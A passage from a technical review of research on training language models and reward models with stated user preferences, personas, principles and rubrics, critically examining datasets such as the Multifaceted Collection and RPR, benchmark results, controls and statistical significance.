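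In a dataset where 95% of the winners are the responses that would have won without the context, a model that ignores the context can reach 95% accuracy. If it assigns the usual winner a probability of 95%, its loss is $-(0.95\log 0.95 + 0.05\log 0.05)$, or about 0.20. The model could learn most of what the labels contain without reading the context, and using the context could reduce the loss by at most another 0.20.

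Preference Bench is close to this second case. GPT-4 generated its 1,998 comparisons and their criteria. Pitis and colleagues ran nine models on it and on three test sets where the winner depends on the context. The last column of the table leaves out their own reward model, which they trained on RPR.

| Test set | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|
| Preference Bench | 80–95% | 81–95% |
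| RPR, criteria | 49–52% | 68–93% |
| RPR, scenarios | 49–52% | 63–81% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 50–57% | 56–69% |

Prometheus-2, which its developers trained on the same kind of data as Preference Bench, scored 95.0% on that benchmark without the criterion and 95.1% with it. Its accuracy on RPR with criteria was 80%. Preference Bench alone could not have shown how well the model uses a criterion.

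For Multifaceted Bench, Pitis and colleagues paired answers to the same request, much as Lee and colleagues did for training. The preferred answer is nearly impossible to predict without the system message, as intended, but it remains difficult to predict with it. Even a reward model trained on both datasets reached only 86% on Multifaceted Bench, compared with 98% on RPR with criteria. It had seen fewer examples from the Multifaceted Collection, which may explain part of the gap. The labels are another likely cause, because if 24% of the reference answers do not comply with their own system messages, some "chosen" answers suit the message no better than the rejected ones.

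Pitis and colleagues trained their own reward model on one randomly selected half of each RPR pair, together with 13,333 ordinary comparisons from UltraFeedback.

### Labels, scores, principles and rubrics

A stated preference can be much shorter than a system message. The simplest form is a label for the domain, which a developer can expand into a sentence. Pitis and colleagues did this when they added context to RewardBench, giving every coding subset the same sentence asking for working code without bugs. One sentence covers many comparisons with almost no work, but it doesn't separate users who want only code from those who want an explanation, because both are asking about code.

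In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) record only whether a response satisfies a named principle, yes or no. They avoid scores from 1 to 5, which look more precise and are easy to average across annotators, because people have different ideas of what separates a 3 from a 4. This problem is worse for narrow qualities. It is hard to say, for example, where "concise" ends and "very concise" begins.

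A target score can also become part of the instruction. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) used four writing-style rubrics, each with three target levels: low, moderate and extremely high. A strong language model wrote responses aimed at each level, then condensed the rubric and the level into a system prompt of two or three sentences. For a film review under a rubric that rewards unconventional prose, the high target became an instruction to write something fragmented and illogical, and the low target became an instruction to write clearly and conventionally. Each pair of responses appears twice in the data, under different system prompts, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped.

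Gallego also tested whether the responses matched their target scores, which Lee and colleagues did not do for their training data. He had two models write the responses and a third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, grade them out of 100. Responses aimed at a low score averaged 14 for one model and 23 for the other, while those aimed at an extremely high score averaged 96 and 98, so the responses in such a pair clearly differ in the stated quality. However, the dataset has only 900 samples, and four rubrics cover a tiny part of what users might want.

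Written principles are an older way to state preferences. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) wrote 14 principles for judging responses, such as being concise, and had a language model compare two responses under each one. The gap between the model's log probabilities for answering "A" and "B" measured how strongly a principle favoured one response. They averaged this gap over both orders of the responses to offset any bias towards the first position. Each training example for the reward model then included several randomly selected principles, and the label came from the one with the largest gap.

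Sun and colleagues also wrote a negative version of each principle and randomly swapped some of these in. This is an easy way to reverse preferences, but it can produce strange principles. The negative version of conciseness calls for a response that avoids addressing the task, which hardly any user would want. The RPR instructions rule out such criteria by allowing only those that reasonable people might adopt.

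A later dataset, from *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), pairs hand-written principles with more careful labels. The team curated 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and set aside 50 for a test set. Ten models wrote responses meant to follow a given principle, and four other models ranked them. The team kept an ordering only where at least three of the four supported it. Two people then checked every ranking, and the team kept the 1,002 that both considered valid. The two checkers agreed 89% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.57. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, as happens when checkers approve most of what they see.

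### Who writes the statement

The Multifaceted Collection and RPR contain a model's ideas about what people might want. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences in RPR may not match those of all users, and that the data are mostly English and limited to single exchanges. They call for more datasets with context, preferably from people. Lee and colleagues concede that people could not feasibly evaluate their whole training set. The system messages in the Multifaceted Collection are also tidier than many real requests, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote each one for a specific request and each covers four dimensions. A user may mention one preference, leave it vague or contradict it later.

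In 2025 and 2026, several teams had people write the statements, mostly for test sets. For *Omni-Reward*, annotators wrote criteria based on the request, and the test set has 3,725 comparisons across text, images, video, audio and 3D models. But its training data include 69,000 pairs with preferences written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o started from two existing responses and wrote a preference that would favour one of them, whereas a user normally states a preference before seeing any response.

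For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators with legal knowledge wrote a rubric for each task, and a language model scored responses against it when a fixed rule couldn't. A person then checked each pair, and the team kept the pair only if that person agreed with the automatic label. This made the remaining labels more reliable but probably also removed difficult cases. For *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), five annotators graded 5,660 responses against rubrics of stated preferences that they had not written themselves, and unsatisfactory responses went back for rewriting.

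People can also explain a choice after making it. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared research reports and gave the main reason for each choice in one to three sentences. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), three engineers explained their preferences on 30 samples from each dataset, and a language model merged the explanations into general criteria. Such reasons come from the person who made the choice rather than from a model's guess. They may still be rationalisations, and a comment about two particular responses usually needs rewriting before it can guide a new response.

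*OpenRubrics* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need the annotator's explanation. A model reads responses that people have already ranked and writes criteria that could account for the ranking. The team keeps the criteria only if a model that applies them reproduces the human labels. This removes criteria that favor the wrong response, but it can't confirm the annotator's actual reason. If the winning response was both longer and more accurate, "prefers detail" and "prefers accuracy" would both pass.

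Wang and colleagues drew on a much larger body of human writing, the public dataset HelpSteer3-Feedback, in which more than 7,000 people from over 80 regions commented on responses to 40,821 prompts. A language model extracted principles from the comments, marked whether the response satisfied each one and cited the supporting words. The team discarded principles whose citation did not match the comment and those that the response only partly satisfied. Three volunteers checked 126 samples, and their majority verdict agreed with the extraction 88.9% of the time.

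In the strictest filtering step, Wang and colleagues kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same response had mentioned something similar. This cut about 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, and most of the distinct principles left are single words such as "clarity". The filter guards against careless or eccentric comments, but it also removes preferences that only one annotator held, even if clearly stated. Their test set, PrincipleBench, has a similar limitation. Its 487 comparisons rest on seven principles about faults such as incorrect information and repetition, and the team kept only judgements on which all three annotators agreed. Almost everyone dislikes these faults, so the test provides little evidence of how a model handles preferences that differ between people.

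## Does stating the preference beat leaving it out when all else is equal?

To separate the effect of stating preferences from the effect of better or more varied responses, researchers have to train two copies of the same model on the same responses, one with the preferences stated in the input and one without.

### The same answers with and without system messages

Lee and colleagues made this comparison with Janus, the 7-billion-parameter model they trained on the Multifaceted Collection. They used supervised fine-tuning to produce four versions of Mistral 7B v0.2, an open base model.

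Two versions were trained on generally helpful answers. To get these answers, the team replaced the preference messages with default system messages from existing chatbots and had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same requests again. Some defaults are as bland as "You are a helpful assistant", but one promises a tip of 1,000 dollars for good work, and another forbids refusals, however illegal or immoral the request. One of the two versions was trained with the default messages included, and the other with only the requests and answers. The remaining two versions were trained on the tailored answers in the Multifaceted Collection, one with the preference messages and one without.

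| System message in training | Answers in training | Multifaceted Bench (1 to 5) | MT-Bench (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| Default | Generally helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| None | Tailored | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Stated preferences | Tailored | 4.17 | 7.74 |

With no messages in training, switching from helpful to tailored answers raised the score by 0.13 on Multifaceted Bench and 0.20 on MT-Bench. Adding messages that stated the preferences GPT-4 Turbo had followed when writing those answers raised the scores by another 0.16 and 0.13. Nearly half of the total 0.29-point gain on Multifaceted Bench came from the answers alone, so comparing Janus only with the model trained on helpful answers would overstate the effect of stating the preferences.

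The 0.16 is the figure that matters here, because the two versions behind it learned from the same answers. Without messages, the task is harder. Each request appears three times in the data with three different answers, and nothing in the input determines which one to give. Write $x$ for the request, $z$ for the missing message and $y$ for the answer. The best a model can do under supervised fine-tuning is to reproduce the overall mix:

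$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z).$$

If half the training answers to the string request are bare code and half include an explanation, a model trained without messages will produce each kind half the time. A model trained with the message $z$ can learn $p(y\mid x,z)$ directly, and so learns when to explain. If the model trained without messages is later given the instruction "Give working code and nothing else", it has to rely on what it learned about instructions elsewhere.

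### What the 0.16 points measure

Every item on Multifaceted Bench comes with a system message, a paragraph of preferences placed before the request. One version was trained on 197,000 of these messages, while the format was unfamiliar to the version trained without them. Some of the 0.16 difference may come from familiarity with the format, which is useful but isn't evidence that a model learns more from an answer when it also sees the reason for it.

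MT-Bench asks ordinary questions without a stated preference, so practice in reading preferences should matter much less there. The gain was 0.13 on a ten-point scale, measured on only 160 prompts. Lee and colleagues give no error margins for these scores. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which would be modest on this scale, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.17. Scoring both versions on the same questions reduces that somewhat, but a gain of 0.13 could still easily be chance. Adding default messages to the helpful answers also raised the MT-Bench score by 0.12, even though those messages expressed no individual's preferences. So the larger gain can't be separated from the effect of practice, and the MT-Bench gain is too small to trust.

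The result on Multifaceted Bench is less likely to be due to chance in the choice of test items, because the benchmark has 921 of them. If individual scores vary by 0.7 points, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03. The gain also looks large compared with the effect of more data. Janus scored 4.14 after training on a third of the collection and 4.17 after training on all of it.

However, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, included for reference, scores 4.27 in that comparison but 4.10 in the paper's main results on the same test. That 0.17 gap is as large as the effect in question. Mistral's own instruction-tuned model scores 3.93 in both places, so the discrepancy may be an isolated mistake rather than a change in the judge's standards. Even so, repeating the experiment with several training runs for each of the four versions would be more convincing than a single score for each.

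The choice of judge is another weakness. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training and the test data, and it scored the responses using its own reference answers. This could easily inflate the 0.13 gained by switching to tailored answers, since a model trained on them learns to write like the references. It explains the 0.16 less well, because both versions were trained on the same tailored answers. Still, the score measures how well a response fits GPT-4 Turbo's interpretation of each message. The human evaluators compared Janus with Mistral's instruction-tuned model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but not with the version trained without messages.

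### Preference pairs with and without a persona

All four versions learned from single answers. Lee and colleagues also trained on preference pairs, but only with the messages included. DPO on these pairs raised the score from 4.14 to 4.24 for the version trained on a third of the data. Supervised fine-tuning on the full collection reached only 4.17, so the model probably learned something from the pairs that it did not learn from more single answers.

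Using a reward model trained on the pairs to pick the best of 64 responses to each request also raised the score, from 4.14 to 4.28 for the version without DPO and from 4.24 to 4.31 for the version with it. The team didn't train a counterpart of either model with the preferences removed. These pairs wouldn't have made a good test anyway, because the label is close to arbitrary without the system message.

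In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on the same pairs with and without a stated preference, using pairs whose labels are meaningful even when no preference is stated. They took 2,449 pairs from BeaverTails, which covers advice on sensitive subjects, 1,059 from Anthropic's dialogues, and 328 from a set of memory aids for vocabulary. For each pair, Llama 405B, a large open model, wrote a one-sentence persona describing a user who would prefer the chosen response. The team then trained two versions of Llama 8B, a much smaller model, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Only one version had the persona in its input.

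In the main test, both versions received a persona. This makes the comparison a fair test of the training, because the version trained without personas also had a chance to follow them. For the advice and dialogue questions, the team rewrote the personas in the first person so that they read like something a user might type. They could not do this for the memory aids, where the prompt is a single word, so the version trained without personas was at a disadvantage there. Prometheus, a model trained to judge responses, judged which response fitted the persona better and which answered the question better. It compared each pair in both orders, and a response won only if Prometheus picked it both times.

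In another test, only the version trained with personas received the persona. Comparing the two tests shows roughly how much of the benefit comes from having the persona at the time of use. The table gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, that the version trained with personas won, so 50% means no difference. Both tests took each persona from the most similar question in the training data, because a persona inferred from the test question's own responses could give the answer away.

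| Dataset | Fit, only one version sees the persona | Fit, both see it | Quality, only one version sees the persona | Quality, both see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 88% | 66% | 49% | 55% |
| Anthropic dialogues | 74% | 55% | 34% | 49% |
| Memory aids | 87% | 62% | 42% | 59% |

The version trained with personas loses most of its lead in fitting the persona when both versions are given the persona. Its win rate falls from 38 points above 50% to 16 on BeaverTails, and from 24 to 5 on Anthropic's dialogues. Win rates aren't additive, so these drops don't give exact shares of the lead, but providing the persona appears to do more than training on personas. A benefit from training remains on all three datasets. It is weakest on Anthropic's dialogues, where the version trained with personas won 204 of the 500 comparisons, lost 169 and tied the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap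 at least that wide about 7% of the time.

In the quality columns, where the judge considers only how well a response answers the question, tailored responses often lose to untailored ones, probably because they appeal to fewer people. When both versions tailor their responses, the one trained with personas does about as well or better. The loss in quality therefore comes from tailoring, and training on stated preferences doesn't seem to add to it.

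Training on personas helped more with uncommon tastes. Balepur and colleagues also had Llama 405B infer personas from the rejected responses, describing people who might reasonably have preferred them. They combined fit and quality into one measure, on which 0 means no difference and 100 means winning every decided comparison. The version trained with personas led by an average of about 13 for personas inferred from chosen responses and about 23 for those inferred from rejected ones. This may be because ordinary DPO teaches a model the majority's taste, which already suits users who share it. On memory aids, though, the lead was smaller for personas inferred from rejected responses (13) than for those inferred from chosen ones (21).

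The result is more surprising because the model could have reduced its DPO loss without using the persona, yet it learned to use it. The chosen response won in every training pair, and the persona only described someone who would prefer it. The team also tried training on the rejected responses with their own personas, but this helped little, which they attributed to the lower average quality of those responses.

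Prometheus is an imperfect judge. Its verdicts of win, loss or tie matched human verdicts 66% of the time for quality and those of two of the paper's authors 62% of the time for fit, compared with about 33% for random guessing. So Balepur and colleagues also recruited eight students, who wrote 144 personas of their own and rated both versions' responses from 1 to 5. On BeaverTails questions, the students rated the version trained with personas significantly better at adapting to their personas and about as good at answering. On Anthropic's dialogues, it adapted slightly better but answered the questions slightly less well. Eight students is a small group, but they judged how well responses fit preferences they had written themselves, which a model judge cannot do.

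The two versions were not fully equal, because Llama 405B was given both responses and the winner before it wrote the personas, which therefore passed some of a larger model's knowledge to the smaller one. Balepur and colleagues compare this to distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, since any informative statement adds something to the data, but the gain might have been different if the annotators had written their own reasons. The personas were least accurate for the memory aids, where the team suggests asking people directly why they prefer a response.

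Training a model to follow personas can also make it follow harmful or irrelevant ones. Balepur and colleagues assumed every persona was harmless and relevant, but they show that their model can produce inaccurate, biased or irrelevant text to suit a persona that isn't.

### Reward models that see the context

Reward models make it easier to separate the benefit of stating a preference at the time of use from the benefit of stating it in training, because the responses are fixed and the model only scores them. Pitis and colleagues started with Mistral RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on ordinary preference pairs. They tested it on the RPR pairs without context, then with context, and again with context after training it on RPR. They repeated the experiment with a smaller reward model based on Google's Gemma 2B.

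| Reward model and type of context | No context | With context, before training | With context, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, criteria | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Mistral 7B, scenarios | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 2B, criteria | 51.1% | 76.1% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 2B, scenarios | 51.1% | 65.5% | 90.9% |

For Mistral RM, showing the criterion added 36 points, and training on contexts added another 12. With ordinary preference training alone, the model could already use a plain criterion most of the time. Training on contexts mattered more for scenarios, which are less direct. Showing the scenario added 24 points, and training added another 21. Training also mattered more for the smaller model, adding 21 points on criteria and 25 on scenarios.

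Larger models could do more without this training. Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 92.5% on criteria and 81.1% on scenarios, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 90.1% and 74.8%. Mistral RM, though much smaller than the Llama model, still beat both after training. These models are from 2024, and the benefit of training may shrink further as models get better at following instructions, at least for criteria as clear as those in RPR.

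Some of the gain from training may come from similarity between the training and test data. Their prompts don't overlap, but the same GPT-4 Turbo procedure produced both sets. Training Mistral RM on a mixture of other datasets that included stated criteria raised its accuracy on RPR criteria to 93.1%. Training with contexts in general therefore accounts for part of the 12-point gain, and training on this particular kind of pair probably accounts for the rest.

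The context also has to be the right one. In a preliminary experiment, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) compared principles that models wrote for themselves with principles written by GPT-4o and filtered to keep only those that led to the known correct judgement. The models' own principles barely improved their judgements. With the filtered principles, one model's score on difficult chat comparisons rose from 75.9 to 77.8 and another's from 64.0 to 68.0. Because the filter used the correct answers, these gains are closer to an upper limit than to what a developer could expect.

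### Why the missing control would end at chance

Pitis and colleagues did not train a reward model on the RPR pairs with the contexts removed. The result of that control is certain without running it.

As with the conflicting records for the string function, a model that isn't given the context does best by assigning A and B equal rewards, so training would bring the two rewards closer together. A large model might memorise which response won in each training example, but those labels are random, so memorising them wouldn't help it with new prompts.

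Different training wouldn't help either, because a reward model that isn't given the context scores a response the same under both contexts. If it scores response A above response B, it is right only under the context that favors A, so its accuracy across both contexts is exactly 50%.

The result on RPR is therefore real, but it follows partly from how the dataset was built. It shows that reward models can use a stated preference and that training makes them better at it. It can't show how much a developer would lose by leaving preferences out of ordinary data, where a model can predict most winners without them. Measuring that loss requires pairs from which a model can learn something even without the stated preference.

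### Reinforcement learning with and without principles

Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, on data of that kind. It takes a written principle, a request and several responses, then writes out its reasoning, a score for each response and a ranking. Reinforcement learning rewards it mainly for agreeing with the consensus ranking of other models. The training set contains about 4,000 rankings, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs.

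On the team's test set of principles kept out of training, the model ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly. The team also trained a version on 173,000 comparisons without the principles, and it ordered 67.4% correctly when tested without them. That is still well above chance, presumably because ten models of varying ability wrote the responses, and a strong model's response tends to be better under most principles. But it is lower than the 71.3% that Qwen3-8B, the team's starting model, reached with the principles and no extra training.

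The loss varied by subject. Without principles, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 57.5% on programming requests but only from 84.4% to 75.6% on safety requests. On mathematics, the version without principles scored 68.2%, slightly above the 66.6% that Qwen3-8B reached with them. A principle presumably matters less when the correct answer looks better even without it.

Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and use at once, so the 14.5-point drop reflects the combined effect. To isolate the benefit of training with principles, they would have needed to also test the model trained without them when it was given the principles in use, as Balepur and colleagues did with personas.

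Another experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that stating the preference isn't enough by itself. When they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same data, principles included, accuracy fell to 62.3%, lower than both the untrained model and the version trained by reinforcement learning without principles. They suspect that supervised fine-tuning led the model to memorise its training examples. Janus did improve with supervised fine-tuning, but it was learning to write responses, whereas RewardAnything had to rank other models' responses.

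Wang and colleagues come closer to testing whether training on varied principles helps when the principle in use stays the same. They compared two reward models on a single principle, accuracy of information. One was trained on many principles and the other only on that one. The model trained on many principles scored 2.0% higher on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer correct responses to wrong ones that look more polished, and 0.5% lower on JudgeBench, another benchmark. Both models were given the same principle, so the gain on RM-Bench can't come from choosing a better one. It suggests that training on many principles can improve judgement on one of them. Wang and colleagues liken this to earlier findings that training on several tasks can help with each. But both models were trained with stated principles, so the comparison doesn't show whether stating a principle is better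 than leaving it out.

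## Do the resulting models follow preferences they have not seen?

Nobody can write down every preference in advance, so a developer who trains a model on stated preferences needs it to follow new ones too. Lee and colleagues built Janus to be a single model that could serve users whose tastes were absent from its training data, without being retrained for each of them.

### What counts as unseen

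Suppose some requests in the training data come with the instruction "Give working code and nothing else" and others with "Write for someone new to programming". A later user who types "Skip the explanation, I just need the function" is stating a familiar preference in new words. A user who wants bare code that a beginner can read is combining two familiar values in a new way. A blind user may want code that makes sense when a screen reader reads it aloud. If no training message concerned how an answer sounds, this is a new kind of value, and the model can't satisfy it by rewording or recombining the preferences it trained on. It would have to rely on information about screen readers from pretraining and on a general tendency to follow system messages.

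To check that the messages in Multifaceted Bench were new, Lee and colleagues measured how much they overlap with the training messages. Their measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n},$$

which runs from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for identical texts. The average between test and training messages was 0.17. That is lower than the 0.21 they found between different preference descriptions for the same request within the training set.

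As in the training set, different wording doesn't guarantee a different preference. "Give working code and nothing else" and "Skip the explanation, I just need the function" score 0, although they ask for the same thing. "Explain the idea behind the code" and "Leave out the idea behind the code" ask for opposite things but score 0.77 because they share five consecutive words.

Multifaceted Bench leaves out any request that appears in the training data, so its requests are new. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training and test messages by much the same procedure, and every message covers the same four dimensions. One test message casts the model as a physics tutor for people with a moderate grasp of the subject, which closely resembles the Python mentor in the training data. The benchmark therefore mainly tests new wording and new combinations. Some of its values may be of a new kind, but nobody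 has separated these from the rest, so an average score can't show how well a model handles them.

### Janus and its rivals

For the human comparisons, Lee and colleagues drew one of the three system messages for each of the 315 requests. Korean undergraduates with good English then compared Janus's response with a rival's. They saw the system message, a reference answer and a scoring rubric, and could pick either response or mark both as good or both as poor. The students preferred Janus's response or marked both as good in 75.2% of the comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct, 72.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% with the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

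Including ties makes these figures look more impressive than they are. If two equally good models tie on a share $t$ of comparisons and split the rest, each wins or ties $(1+t)/2$ of them. So two equal models would get the 66.4% against GPT-4 if about a third of the comparisons were ties. For the result against Mistral's model, half would have to be ties, so a real lead is more likely there. In their introduction, Lee and colleagues instead give win rates of 74.8%, 70.8% and 57.9% and name a later version of GPT-4, without explaining the difference. Janus also tended to write longer responses than Mistral's model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its responses were about as long as the reference answers the students could see, which may have helped it.

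GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, gave these average scores from 1 to 5 on the whole test set:

| Model | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.91 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 4.03 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4.10 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 4.10 |
| Janus | 4.17 |
| Janus with DPO | 4.24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.35 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 4.39 |

All of these models date from 2023 or the first half of 2024, and much stronger ones have long replaced them. Even at the time, though, Janus's lead over the best open model of its size was small. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta trained as a general assistant, was only 0.07 behind. Its 70-billion-parameter sibling scored slightly above GPT-4 Turbo, even though GPT-4 Turbo had written the reference answers and was doing the judging. So a model didn't need the Multifaceted Collection to score well on these preferences.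 (A good general answer can satisfy much of a rubric, so a high score isn't proof that a model adapted to the message.)

### More stated preferences or a stronger base model?

If a model's ability to follow new preferences depends on training on many others, more system messages should help. Lee and colleagues tested this by training Mistral 7B with one, two or three system messages for each of the same 66,000 requests. They also trained other base models on the collection. The table shows the judge's scores on the five parts of Multifaceted Bench, each named after the benchmark that supplied its requests. The row for three messages comes from the paper's main results because the one in its scaling experiment appears to be misaligned.

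| Base model and messages per request | AlpacaEval | FLASK | Koala | MT-Bench | Self-Instruct | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, one | 4.41 | 4.01 | 4.36 | 4.08 | 4.03 | 4.18 |
| Mistral 7B, two | 4.42 | 4.05 | 4.39 | 4.10 | 4.01 | 4.19 |
| Mistral 7B, three (Janus) | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.41 | 4.11 | 4.01 | 4.20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.41 | 4.01 | 4.41 | 4.08 | 4.03 | 4.19 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.50 | 4.30 | 4.50 | 4.23 | 4.08 | 4.32 |
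| Llama 3 8B | 4.50 | 4.40 | 4.34 | 4.31 | 4.14 | 4.34 |

The means here weight each part equally, so Janus has 4.20 rather than 4.17. Tripling the data raised the mean by about 0.03, which is only about the size of the sampling error, though Lee and colleagues describe the effect of scaling as evident. Replacing Mistral 7B with Llama 3 8B raised the mean by 0.13, as did moving from the smaller Llama 2 model to the larger one.

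Variety may still matter. Even the smallest training set, with one message per request, had about 66,000 different messages, and the benefit of variety may have levelled off well before that point. An experiment with a few hundred or a few thousand messages would have shown where. In the comparison between base models, four of the five scores for Llama 2 7B are identical to those for Mistral 7B with one message per request, which could be coincidence or a copying error.

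The collection was still useful with a stronger base model. Llama 3 8B trained on it averaged 4.34, while Meta's instruction-tuned version averaged 4.17 when weighted the same way. But more than half of that difference came from the FLASK requests. The two models were level on the Koala requests, and Meta's version was slightly ahead on Self-Instruct.

### Reward models on another dataset's contexts

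Testing a model on contexts from a different dataset is more demanding. A context in RPR is a single criterion or a short scenario, while one in Multifaceted Bench is a paragraph combining four preferences. Testing an RPR-trained reward model on Multifaceted Bench therefore changes the format as well as the preferences, although GPT-4 Turbo wrote both datasets.

Pitis and colleagues found that the skill transfers. Training on RPR raised Mistral RM's accuracy on Multifaceted Bench from 67.9% to 78.7%, and the smaller Gemma reward model's from 59.7% to 68.1%.

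They also trained Mistral RM on other data mixtures. The Preference Collection is the training counterpart of Preference Bench, so its criteria are explicit but rarely decide the winner. UltraFeedback supplied ordinary comparisons. All the tests in the table supply a context. An asterisk means the training mixture included the same kind of data as the test.

| Added training data | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench | HHH | RewardBench |
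|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% | 90.5% | 83.3% |
| Preference Collection | 90.8% | 79.8% | 64.1% | 89.1% | 87.0% |
| Preference Collection, Multifaceted Collection, UltraFeedback | 93.1% | 86.1% | 84.7%* | 91.0% | 86.2% |
| RPR, UltraFeedback | 98.5%* | 96.2%* | 78.7% | 91.9% | 87.1% |
| All four | 98.3%* | 96.2%* | 86.3%* | 91.0% | 87.4% |

The mixture containing the Multifaceted Collection gained 16.8 points on Multifaceted Bench. The mixture with RPR had none of that data and gained 10.8 points, nearly two thirds as much. On both kinds of RPR context, the mixture without RPR achieved a little over half the gain that RPR produced, so some of the skill transfers both ways.

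Training on the Preference Collection alone improved accuracy on RPR but reduced it on Multifaceted Bench by 3.8 points. Some of that drop may be chance, since the test has 918 comparisons. But training on pairs with a predictable winner does little to teach a model to use the context. The Preference Collection's criteria are also more like those in RPR than like a long system message. The number of stated preferences in a dataset may therefore matter less than how often they change which response wins.

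HHH and RewardBench consist of ordinary comparisons, to which Pitis and colleagues added one sentence of context per category. HHH has about 220 human judgements on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The context raised accuracy on HHH from 88.7% to 91.9% for the model trained on RPR and from 89.1% to 90.5% for the model without that training. These gains amount to about seven and three comparisons, too few to show a real difference between the models. On RewardBench, which has 2,985 comparisons, the context added 3.3 points for the model trained on RPR (83.8% to 87.1%) and 1.5 points for the other (81.8% to 83.3%).

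This is better evidence that training on artificial reversals helps with ordinary comparisons. But training on the Preference Collection worked almost as well on RewardBench, so the benefit isn't specific to reversals. The added contexts also specify qualities most people want anyway, such as working code and the refusal of dangerous requests.

Pitis and colleagues came closer to testing a new kind of value with an instruction that RPR's rules exclude. They told the models that they wanted bad examples, so poor responses should get higher ratings. On Preference Bench, Mistral RM still agreed with the ordinary labels 50.5% of the time, and training on RPR reduced this to 29.3%. The trained model normally agrees with about 92% of those labels, so if it had followed the instruction fully, agreement would have fallen to about 8%. The training helped with a preference quite unlike the ones in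 the data, but the model still often favored the response it would normally prefer.

### Reward models that take a written principle

By 2025, Yu and colleagues were treating following new preferences as the main purpose of a reward model. They compare a reward model that follows principles to a language model that follows instructions. A developer writes down what to reward, without collecting new data or retraining the model.

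RewardAnything was tested on 50 principles it had not seen, drawn from the same five categories as the 150 it trained on. Its accuracy was similar in all five, between 81.1% and 84.2%. This is good evidence that it can apply a new principle of a familiar type, but the test did not measure how it handles principles from an unfamiliar category.

RewardAnything's overall accuracy of 81.9% was close to that of GPT-4.1, a much more general model from OpenAI (82.5%), and DeepSeek-V3 (80.7%). Both had an advantage because they were among the four models whose consensus supplied the correct rankings. RewardAnything had learned from rankings made in much the same way, so it may have picked up some of the panel's tendencies along with the ability to interpret a principle. Its accuracy fell to 73.9% when it had to give scores without first writing out its reasoning, which suggests that reasoning helps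 it apply unfamiliar principles.

For RM-Bench, which includes polished but wrong responses, the team gave the model a principle that put factual accuracy above style and length. On the hardest pairs, RewardAnything chose correctly 84.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the original Qwen3-8B. Six conventional reward models scored between 35% and 56%, though some figures in that comparison come from earlier papers and may not reflect the same principle. Yu and colleagues also got better results when the wording of a principle set clear priorities among its goals and organised them as structured rules.

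For a harder case, they wrote a single complex principle outside the pool of 200: a model should refuse harmful requests without turning away safe ones, and should refuse gently and offer an alternative. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts with RewardAnything as the only source of reward, and trained another copy the same way with a conventional reward model from the Skywork series. The copy trained on the principle wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests than the original model or the Skywork copy. It still refused most unsafe requests, and more of its refusals were constructive. This test is useful because the model had to balance goals that partly conflict. But it covers only one principle, and helpfulness and safety are already familiar subjects for a language model.

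Other reward models write their own principles, as DeepSeek's model in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* does for each request. Yu and colleagues object that the same responses can deserve different rankings under different criteria, so a principle the model chooses doesn't account for how people's preferences differ.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed this approach further in *Beyond Length Scaling* with Mix-GRM, which judges two responses to a request by several principles of its own and picks a winner. It averaged 79.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 65.2% for a 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's model. In an early stage of training, they compared two ways of reasoning with an unstructured baseline. Covering a wide range of principles improved accuracy on subjective preferences by 1.1 points but reduced it by 2.0 points on questions with a correct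 answer. Working out the task before judging reduced accuracy on preferences by 2.3 points but improved it by 0.6 points on questions with a correct answer.

Spelling out several criteria therefore seems to help most where taste matters. But every pair in these benchmarks has one fixed winner, and Mix-GRM's input has no separate place for a user's principle. A high benchmark score can't show whether the model would change its verdict for a user who wants something else.

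### Training on a specification first

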